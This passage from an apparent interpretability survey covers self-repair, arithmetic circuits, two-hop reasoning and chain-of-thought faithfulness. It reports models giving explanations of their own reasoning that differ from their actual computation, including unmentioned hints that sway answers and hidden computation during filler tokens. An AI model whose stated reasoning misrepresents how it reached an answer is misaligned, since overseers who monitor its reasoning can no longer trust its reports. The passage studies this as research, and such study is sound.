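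Another explanation starts from superposition, the idea that models store more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. The concepts interfere slightly with one another, and theory predicts that a model computing this way must remove the interference while preserving real signals. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction in six open models. The researchers nudged the stream at an early layer and measured how far they could move it before the later layers changed substantially.

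The models tolerated small nudges, but slightly less so in directions that stood for one concept, such as wealth or gender, than in mixtures of two. With the researchers' typical exponent of 2.3, where 2 would mean no difference, an equal mixture has to be pushed only about 5% further to have the same effect. This kind of error correction also fits self-repair imperfectly, because it should leave real signals alone, and removing a useful head takes away a real signal.

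A simpler possibility is that self-repair has no purpose of its own. Copy suppression improves ordinary predictions, and gates leak because of the function designers chose. Both produce apparent repair when someone removes what they were opposing. This seems to best explain the part of self-repair that consists of weaker opposition. It doesn't yet explain why attention layer 20 in the Chinchilla model contributed more when layer 18 was removed.

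### Is self-repair an artefact of ablation?

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models had learned self-repair, but the rescaling result made them more cautious. An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. The network was not trained for such states, so some apparent repair may be an accident of how it behaves in them.

The choice of ablation affects the results. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the examined tokens when the replacement came from other text, and on all of them when the replacement was zero. Zero ablation of another head sometimes raised the right word's logit even though the head had been helping. Using values from real text reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the Hydra study, for example, one layer's output came from a different prompt while the rest of the model was still processing the one about Honus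 Wagner.

Even so, ablation can't have created all of the compensation. Patrawala and colleagues saw neighbouring layers oppose each other in undisturbed runs, and the linear relationships Ahmad and colleagues found hold at signal strengths between those of real true and false statements. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in an image model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the removed part had computed. Compensation depended on what the part had computed, so it was not just a reaction to being disturbed. Language models may differ, since Dam and Gopalakrishnan found damping that was mostly independent of content.

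Models can also recover when the text is damaged but their internal parts are intact. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and then corrupted some of the numbers. Accuracy was still 50% with 40% of positions corrupted. They also found that language models of up to 32 billion parameters could recover from misspelt or missing words. Such errors occur in real use, so the objection about impossible internal states has less force here. But a damaged sequence often still contains enough numbers to work out the rule, and a model that relies on those numbers isn't replacing a lost component.

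## Approximate and exact pathways in addition

Lindsey and colleagues traced two pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum, the other finds its last digit, and the model combines the results to get 95. These pathways compute different parts of the answer, whereas backup heads and compensating layers mostly add support for a token that the model already favours.

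Both pathways run through features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable. In the approximate pathway, a feature for adding a number near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The exact pathway uses only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

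Suppose the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. Those ten numbers all have different last digits, so only 95 ends in 5. Both pathways are needed, because the estimate alone leaves ten candidates and the last digit alone leaves twenty (for two numbers below 100, the sum could be 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195).

If the model in effect picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate, it will be right whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 92 would lead to 95, the correct sum, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. A model that added this way with poor estimates would therefore sometimes be wrong by exactly 10. Haiku's accuracy on sums of two numbers below 100 is 100%, so its estimates must be good enough, or something else must help.

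This method also needs no separate carrying step. The method taught in school adds the 3 and the 5 to get 8 tens, then adds the carried 1 to get 9. The model's estimate is already closer to 95 than to 85.

### How attribution graphs work

The researchers found these pathways using attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so a map of neurons is hard to read. They therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers using a very large set of features that are mostly inactive. The network for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

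This copy is imperfect, with a reconstruction error of about 22%. To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing part back as a fixed correction. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factor at their values from the original run. The copy then gives exactly the model's output on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activity of s × weight of the connection from s to t

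The attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows running from the prompt to the answer. The researchers keep only the most influential features. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

Feature labels are easier to check for addition than for most tasks. There are only 10,000 problems with two numbers below 100, so the researchers could plot a feature's activity on every one. They used the plots to correct some mistakes. For example, they had mislabeled a feature for 6 + 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5 because they had relied on examples of ordinary text.

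The distinction matters because the model can't get from two digits to a general feature for their sum in one step. A feature adds up its inputs and switches on if the total passes a threshold. A feature for pairs that add up to 5 would have to switch on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The two correct pairs contain the same first digits and the same second digits as the two wrong pairs, so their inputs have the same combined total. If both correct pairs pass the threshold, at least one wrong pair must pass it too. The model therefore needs features for particular combinations, such as 6 + 9, before it can have one for all sums ending in 5.

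### Suppressing one pathway at a time

A graph describes the copy, so the pathways it shows need to be tested in the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues did this by multiplying the activity of one group of features by −1 and recording what changed. When they did this to the "ends in 6" features, the rest of the exact pathway weakened, but the features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right first digit but the last digit of 9 + 9.

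Suppressing "ends in 9" made the model answer 91, although 6 + 6 would give a final digit of 2, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for rough size instead weakened the approximate pathway and left the exact one unaffected.

Suppressing the feature for the pair 6 + 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, roughly as expected if the model still had its estimate but had lost the last digit. The range may be narrower than ten numbers because the graph also contains a third pathway, which estimates the sum with moderate precision.

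Evidence from outside arithmetic also supports the feature labels. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6 + 9 feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

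These experiments confirm the two pathways better than they rule out others. Multiplying a signal by −1 reverses it, which is a stronger intervention than removing it. The researchers often needed such strong interventions to change the output, probably because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also froze attention patterns during the tests, which prevented any head from compensating by changing where it attends, as GPT-2 small's backup heads do.

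The graphs include only active features, so they would miss an inactive backup mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Across 20 prompts, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence a graph predicted one feature would have on another and the measured effect of removing the first. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

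### What the model said it had done

In another test, the researchers asked the model for the sum in one word, then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When the researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same kinds of features as for the sum alone.

The model's explanation is a valid way to reach 95, and the last digit did come from combining 6 and 9, as described. The model has memorised that combination, as many people have. However, the graph shows no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens digits. The steps in the explanation are sequential, whereas the pathways ran in parallel. The explanation also omits the estimate near 92, which played the role that the carry has in the explanation. A carrying step could still exist in the part of the computation that the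 graph misses, but the experiments give no evidence of one.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the way the model learns to describe addition differs from the way it learns to perform it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model learns to explain carrying the 1 from the many explanations people wrote in its training text. But it has to learn to add "in its head" without such hints, so it develops its own method.

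This is plausible, but the researchers traced only the answer, not the explanation. A graph for the word "carried" would be a useful test. If the model were copying human explanations, that word should depend mainly on features for such explanations and very little on the pathways that produced 95.

### Heuristics and rotations

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe addition differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studies the open models Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They argue that models use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each favour certain answers. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each push the model slightly towards 158.

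The researchers first found a circuit that kept 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance on arithmetic when they set everything else to its average value. The circuit worked well with only about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers, and 91% of those neurons fitted a recognisable rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The drop was limited partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Removing neurons from several relevant rules at once lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

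Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something more orderly. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that a number's vector contains its size along a line and its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On a circle that repeats every T numbers, the number a has this angle:

angle = 360° × a / T

The model can then add two numbers by adding their angles, much like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle for 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°, ignoring full turns. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the circle for 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. These add up to 342°, the position of 95.

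To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the vector for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. Patching in only the part that the line and circles describe raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial description of the same size raised it by only 3.09. So the model uses this representation, but they could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and they allow that rotation may be one of several methods the model uses together.

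### Separate digits and the problem of carrying

In a third description, different neurons handle different columns of digits. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B whose activity depended mainly on one pair of digits, such as the two units digits. They then ran the model on 347 + 231, which is 578, but gave the units neurons the values they had on 261 + 512, which is 773. The model answered 573, so only the last digit changed.

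Across 200 pairs of additions, such swaps changed the answer exactly as intended 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The interventions were also not very selective, since about 60% of the neurons in each MLP layer that the researchers examined in Llama 3 8B belonged to one of these digit circuits.

Unlike 36 + 59, none of these problems involved carrying. In a further test, the researchers took the units neurons' values from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If those neurons also handled the carry, the answer should have changed from 578 to 582. It shifted mainly towards 572, so the carry seems to come from somewhere else.

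*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes how a different model, Qwen3-4B, computes the carry when it adds three ten-digit numbers. Qwen writes the sum one digit at a time from the left, so it needs the carry from the columns further right before it has written them. According to the paper, it combines an exact total for the current column with an approximate value for everything to the right.

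Take 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. The carry into the hundreds is the whole-number part of:

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The carry is therefore 1, and the first digit is 6. If the true value were 1.98, a small error could push the model's estimate past 2 and make the digit one too high. As this account predicts, Wen and colleagues found that errors were most common when the value was close to a whole number. For 36 + 59, the value is 1.5, so a small error would not change the digit.

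Qwen's method, like Haiku's, requires both an exact result about digits and an approximate result about size. But Haiku's estimate covers the whole sum, while Qwen's covers only the columns to the right of the digit it is writing.

Columns may also be less independent than the digit circuits suggest. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) changed single digits of Llama 3 8B's answers by adding a vector to the residual stream, for example to turn 423 into 453. Although the digits could be changed separately, the model doesn't represent them separately, because the vector that changed the tens digit depended on the hundreds digit. A vector learned from answers in the 400s usually failed on answers in the 700s unless Yan first applied a rotation learned from the model. This rotation converts between two ways of representing a digit and is not the one that adds numbers on a circle.

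### Do these accounts conflict?

Some of the differences come from the models and tasks. Llama 3 produces a three-digit sum as a single token, so it has to determine all three digits at once, while Qwen has to determine only the next digit, including any carry into it. But this can't explain all of the differences, because the heuristic and rotation studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the heuristic and digit studies both examined Llama 3 8B.

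Much of the remaining difference between these accounts is in the level at which they describe the model. Nikankin and colleagues would count a neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 as a heuristic. The same neuron could belong to a units circuit and get its information from the circle that repeats every 10 numbers. Among the strongest neurons in their digit circuits, Baeumel and colleagues found one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit and one for even results in the units circuit. This check was small and informal, but it suggests that some heuristics are parts of digit circuits.

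No single description fully explains how models add, though. Haiku, for instance, has features for sums that start with 95, which the circles can't account for. Nikankin and colleagues also argue that the periodic patterns are only part of a larger mechanism.

Researchers disagree about whether these mechanisms amount to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say they don't, because the rules combine in no particular order. Ameisen and colleagues instead describe a "graph of heuristics", in which simple rules feed more complex ones. The Haiku experiments support this description, since suppressing an early feature weakened particular later features but not others. Those experiments covered only one model, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem.

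### Why this differs from a backup

Haiku needs both its approximate and exact pathways to add correctly, so losing either should change the answer or leave the model with no clear answer. GPT-2 small, by contrast, still favours "Mary" when its name mover heads are removed.

Each pathway may still contain redundancy. If ten rules each add 0.15 to a score that must reach 1, they total 1.5. The model can lose any three rules and still answer, but losing a fourth lowers the score to 0.9, which is too low to produce the answer. The modest effect of removing one heuristic in Llama 3 8B fits this pattern. A model could thus need both an estimate and a last digit while having several ways to get each.

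Because the answer needed both pathways, an explanation has to include both, whereas it could arguably omit a backup that did little to produce the answer. "It ends in 5 because 6 + 9 is 15" is true but doesn't explain why the answer is 95 and not 85. "It's somewhere around 92 and ends in 5, so it's 95" covers both pathways briefly, so the number of pathways can't be what kept Haiku from describing its own method.

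## Shortcuts and step-by-step recall in two-hop questions

Completing "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Texas is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but doesn't appear in the question:

capital(state(Dallas)) = capital(Texas) = Austin

A model takes the compositional route if it retrieves Texas and then uses Texas to retrieve Austin. It takes a shortcut if it links Dallas to Austin without going through Texas, perhaps because the two names often appear together in its training text. Unlike Haiku's addition pathways, either route could in principle supply the whole answer by itself.

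### Both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in their attribution graph for this question. In the step-by-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" separately activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to activate "say Austin" features. In the shortcut, the Dallas features activate the "say Austin" features directly.

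The researchers checked the graph against the real model by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas mostly unchanged. These results confirm much of the graph, but they can't distinguish the two routes, because both start from Dallas.

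Changing only the bridge is a better test. The researchers took the California features from a matching question about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas question and suppressed the Texas features. The model then answered "Sacramento". Other replacements worked too, although the features for places that weren't US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, got the same result in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. They translated the model's internal vectors into words and found that "Texas" ranked highly at the word "Dallas" from layer 6 onward. At layer 21, they removed the part of the vector that stood for Texas and added a California part four times as large. The model's top answer changed from Austin, with a probability of 92%, to Sacramento, with 89%. Across a larger set of questions about states and countries,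 such swaps could redirect the answer 92% to 98% of the time.

### Why a swap can't rule out the shortcut

A successful swap shows that the bridge influences the answer, but the shortcut may also contribute, because the swap leaves the link from Dallas to Austin in place.

Suppose the shortcut and the compositional route each add 2 to Austin's logit. Replacing Texas with an equally strong California leaves Austin and Sacramento tied at 2. Doubling California's strength raises Sacramento to 4 and makes it the top answer, even though the shortcut still adds 2 to Austin and mattered as much as the compositional route in the undisturbed run. Real swaps often use extra strength, as the one in Gemma did, so Austin's logit after the swap would be more informative than the new top answer.

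When *ADAG* (2026) steered a cluster of components labelled "Dallas Texas" in Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of Austin fell to 52.7%, while steering several other clusters left it at 95% or more. Austin was still the top answer at 52.7%, which could be due to a shortcut, information about Texas outside the cluster, or steering that was too weak.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that gives more direct evidence that models can do without the first fact. In that work, models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers had removed the first-hop knowledge.

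Finding the bridge inside a model doesn't rule out a shortcut either. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested an automated labelling method on 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries. The method found features for the bridge in 97 graphs, and human reviewers found them in two more. So the bridge is nearly always there for this kind of question, but any of those 99 graphs could also contain a shortcut.

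A bridge can be readable without being used. In Gemma, "Texas" is readable both at the word "Dallas" and at the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. Zahedi and colleagues found that editing the state or country at the end of the question did not redirect the answer, and that only the copy at the city's name affected it.

### Testing questions that have no shortcut

Another approach is to choose questions for which a shortcut is unlikely to exist. The questions in SOCRATES, a test from 2024, were screened against training text to remove those whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together while models were being trained.

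Their example of a risky question is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The intended bridge is 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games. But Johansson is American, so a model could answer "United States" without retrieving the year. The Dallas question would fail the same screen, because many texts mention both Dallas and Austin. The creators also removed questions that models could answer by guessing a common answer or by using only part of the question.

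A model may still fail because it doesn't know one of the facts. SOCRATES therefore scores models on latent composability:

latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly without written steps ÷ two-hop questions where the model knows both facts

If a model can recall both facts for 100 questions and answers 80 of those questions correctly, its latent composability is 80%. In 2024, the best models scored above 80% when the bridge was a country but only about 5% when it was a year, so their ability to compose facts internally already depended on the type of bridge.

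*Opening the Black Box* reports that removing questions with direct shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three, and concludes that much of the apparent reasoning ability is illusory. That conclusion may be too strong, because the remaining questions may combine more obscure facts, which would make them harder even for a model that always works through both steps. The survey also reports that models skip the bridge entity on questions prone to shortcuts, but Haiku activated its Texas features on such a question, so this isn't true in general.

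SOCRATES measures whether a model can compose facts when it has few other ways to answer. We can't tell from a high score which route the model takes when a shortcut is available.

### Newer models compose more

The 2024 figures are out of date for the strongest models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote a new set of questions designed to make shortcuts difficult. One question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but few texts would have reason to connect the two. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

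Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini's figures are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt had to work around this and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong.

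These scores include questions where the model may not have known both facts, so they don't measure latent composability. But many of the bridges are numbers, so the questions are more like the SOCRATES questions about years than the ones about countries, and 60% is a large improvement on the 5% for years.

Gemini and Opus also needed filler to reach their best scores. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. The numbers contain no information about Tesla or radon, but they give the model more token positions in which to compute.

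Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, reports a further jump. In an informal test of 24 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle roughly four or five hops without written reasoning, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One family of questions asks for the element whose atomic number is the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name is on a particular capital's airport, and each version makes the capital harder to identify:

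| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Names Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| Farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Same, but through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Every row has the same final answer, so a direct association between that answer and the last part of the question would help equally in all of them. Astra's falling accuracy suggests that it needs to compute at least some of the added steps, though Subramani allows that Astra may skip others.

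Smaller models still struggle with two-hop questions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. The models recalled nearly every individual fact but answered only about half of the combined questions correctly. They typically erred by giving the bridge, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, so the first hop had evidently worked.

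Accuracy also depends on where the facts come from. *ImplicitHop* (2026) found that every model it tested could combine two facts 100% of the time when they were given in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% of the time when they came from memory. Models can still fail when the facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models learned to recall a birth year stated in the input almost perfectly, but most performed close to random guessing when the question required a link through another person born in the same year. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, after training on a trillion tokens.

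*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) excluded shortcuts differently, by teaching models invented facts. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts, which suggests that a model can learn a fact well enough to repeat it but not in a form it can use halfway through a computation. The models could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This is strong evidence for composition, because no earlier text could have linked the invented fact to the answer.

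### When the bridge comes too late

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, which may explain why a model that stores both facts needed for a two-hop question can fail to combine them. Suppose layer 10 stores the fact that John Lennon married Yoko Ono. If the model doesn't identify Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" until layer 12, layer 10 has already run and can't be used for the second hop.

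Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem in six Llama and Pythia models, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They first filtered out likely shortcuts by deleting part of each question and dropping the question if the model still gave the right answer, such as "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of Imagine is". This catches associations strong enough to show up in the output, but a weaker shortcut could pass the filter and still contribute to the answer.

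To find the layer where the bridge appeared, the researchers copied the vector at "Imagine" into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what the vector stood for. If the model wrote about John Lennon, the vector contained the bridge. When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, and the answer appeared in the vector at the last word at layer 13.5. On questions where the model could state both facts but failed to combine them, the bridge didn't appear until layer 11.9.

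Late resolution can't explain every failure, because in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier on the failed questions, and in Llama 2 7B the difference was only 0.2 of a layer.

Biran and colleagues tested this more directly with a method they call back-patching. They saved the vector from a later layer, ran the same question again and inserted the vector at an earlier layer. In the Lennon example, this would be like sending "Lennon" from layer 12 back to layer 8, so that it could pass through layer 10. For between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the word they patched, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

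This is good evidence that models often contain the missing fact in a usable form. But a success required only one working pair of layers, out of nearly 500 in a 32-layer model, and someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't pick the right pair. Back-patching also gives the model extra processing of every kind, so a success doesn't prove that the original problem was finding the bridge entity too late. In the Llama models, back-patching worked somewhat more often at the last word than at the end of the first hop, so the problem may often be in the second hop itself.

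Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a related fault in a small transformer trained from scratch on made-up facts. The model learned to combine facts it had never seen together, but only if the second fact had served as a second hop in training. If it had seen that fact only on its own, it always failed.

Their explanation is that the lower layers retrieve a single fact on their own, so the upper layers learn only to pass the answer to the output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers instead receive an internal representation of the bridge entity and have to look up a second fact, which they never learned to retrieve. Training the upper layers on facts in this internal form improved performance substantially. Making the upper and lower halves of the network share weights and running them twice also helped, because the second hop can then use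 the same lookup mechanism as the first.

Looping, or running layers more than once, resembles back-patching built into the model. Subramani suspects that looping explains much of Astra's improvement, since it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. According to the post, OpenAI instead attributes the gain to the model being more intelligent. The small-model experiment makes Subramani's explanation plausible, but it remains a guess without a comparison between looped and unlooped versions of the same model.

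Training data can be a limit as well as depth. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two to four hops. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops, while the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. Models may also fail because they promote the bridge too strongly. *Opening the Black Box* describes work in which later features promoted the bridge so much that it ranked above the answer. This would fit the "Denmark" error better than a late bridge does.

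### When the answer appears before the bridge

Biran and colleagues say that other pathways most likely exist besides the sequential one they studied. Longer questions provide some evidence for this. Liu and colleagues applied the same decoding method to questions with up to four hops in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On two-hop questions, the bridge became readable before the answer, as expected. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, however, the final answer was readable at the last word by layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge wasn't readable at the subject until layer 5.6.

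A model that worked strictly hop by hop couldn't find the answer before it found the first bridge. Liu and colleagues propose that the words of the question as a whole also call up likely answers directly, and that later attention layers then select from what the model has recalled. In GPT-J, disturbing the early activity at the last few words harmed the answers more than disturbing it at the subject. In Llama 3, the stronger model, the subject mattered much more.

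This suggests that weaker models rely more on the direct route. The decoding results alone wouldn't show this, because a word can be readable even if the model doesn't use it, and an early reading might just be a lucky guess at a common answer. The averages also come from different positions in the question. Still, the disturbance experiment suggests that the early activity sometimes affects the answer.

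### What the written explanation reports

Suppose Haiku answers "Austin" and then adds, "Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin." Both statements are true, and together they describe the compositional route, which the swap showed to influence the answer. This explanation matches the computation better than Haiku's account of carrying the 1, for which the graph gave no evidence, but it leaves out the shortcut.

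The seriousness of the omission depends on how much each route contributed, which the published experiments don't establish. If the answer depended mostly on the route through Texas, the sentence leaves out a minor influence. If either route was enough on its own, the sentence leaves out a second sufficient cause. If neither was enough alone, it leaves out something the answer needed.

The match is also little evidence that the model was reporting its own processing. As with carrying the 1, the model could have learned the explanation from people's writing, and it would probably have written the same sentence even if it had used only the shortcut. "Dallas made Austin more likely" would describe the shortcut, but it would be a poor reason to believe the answer, since Dallas could just as easily make Houston more likely.

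The answer may not depend on where the model places Dallas, though a reader might take the sentence to mean that it does. If engineers edited the model's stored fact so that Dallas was in California, the compositional route would lead to Sacramento, but the shortcut would still favour Austin. *Opening the Black Box* cites a study that traced such editing failures to "shortcut neurons", which link the first entity directly to the last.

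## Answers reached both by hidden computation and by written reasoning

If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers, it can copy "Texas" from its own text instead of retrieving the fact again. Both internal routes from Dallas to Austin also remain available, because the model can still read the question.

A causal diagram of these two routes has boxes for the prompt, the written reasoning and the answer. Arrows run from the prompt to the written reasoning and from the written reasoning to the answer. A third arrow runs directly from the prompt to the answer and represents hidden computation that uses the question but not the written steps.

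### How much goes through the chain

Take the earlier triangle problem, with legs of 5 and 12 cm, where the model writes a chain and answers 30. Call the prompt p and the chain c. Let p′ be the same prompt with the two lengths blanked out, and c′ the chain the model writes for it. If Y is the score of the answer "30", then:

total effect = Y(p′, c′) − Y(p, c)

direct share = Y(p′, c) − Y(p, c)

mediated share = Y(p, c′) − Y(p, c)

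Researchers measure the prompt's direct effect on the answer by changing the prompt while keeping the written reasoning fixed. They measure the effect mediated by the reasoning by keeping the original prompt and substituting the reasoning produced from the changed prompt.

Suppose the answer is overdetermined, as in the earlier toy example, where the prompt and the chain each add 1 to the score and a score of 1 is enough. Changing either one lowers the score from 2 to 1, so each accounts for half of the effect. But the answer stays the same, so an experimenter who recorded only answers would estimate both shares as zero. An unchanged answer therefore gives only a lower bound on what the chain contributed.

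*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* describes a test that replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and counts the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. The chain in this example would fail this test, even though it supplied half of the score.

A chain of thought can also carry information that doesn't appear in the text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied hints that changed a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. The hints had a subtle, cumulative influence on what the model wrote, and this influence persisted after the researchers removed the hint. So even the share of an effect that passes through the chain can include causes that a reader wouldn't notice.

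### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

Most of the standard tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks, and collected 100 chains per question, with an average length of four sentences. In the truncation test, they cut the chain short after each sentence and asked for an answer. In the mistake test, they replaced one sentence with a wrong version and let the model write the rest of the chain from there. They scored both tests so that 0 means the answer never changed:

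| Task | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems but on less than 10% of the school science questions. A model can also depend on the chain without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, so most of the changes must have replaced right answers with wrong ones or one wrong answer with another.

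Lanham and colleagues also replaced chains of thought with rows of dots to test whether the extra tokens alone gave the model useful time to compute. The dots didn't improve accuracy. But in Greenblatt's tests, filler numbers improved Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop answers. A recent model may therefore do useful hidden computation while it writes, regardless of what it writes.

In 2023 tests, rewording a model's chain of thought made little difference to its accuracy. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains before answering, seem more sensitive to such changes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing shortened most models' chains by about 60%, apparently because the new wording expressed less doubt and the models stopped too early. Inserting random text often made chains more than 50% longer. A model that gives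 the same answer after an edit may therefore have done much more reasoning to reach it.

A further problem with deleting a step is that the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues therefore generate many continuations after a deletion. They count how many attempts it takes to remove a sentence's content, and measure its effect only when the content is completely gone. Sentences that set out a plan were hard to remove but had large effects once they were gone. A researcher who deleted such a sentence only once could easily conclude that it didn't matter.

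Sometimes a model departs from its written reasoning without any intervention. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then later adds the correct value, 13, to the other two sides, as if it had never made the mistake. The 13 can't have come from the written 16, so some other computation must have produced it.

### When the answer forms before the chain ends

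Lanham and colleagues had no independent measure of the model's internal reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) added one for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to predict the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. They compared the probes with forced answers, where they stopped the model and made it choose, and with a second language model that judged from the text alone whether the first had settled on an answer.

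On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, probes and forced answers were accurate from the start of the chain of thought, long before the text revealed a choice. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

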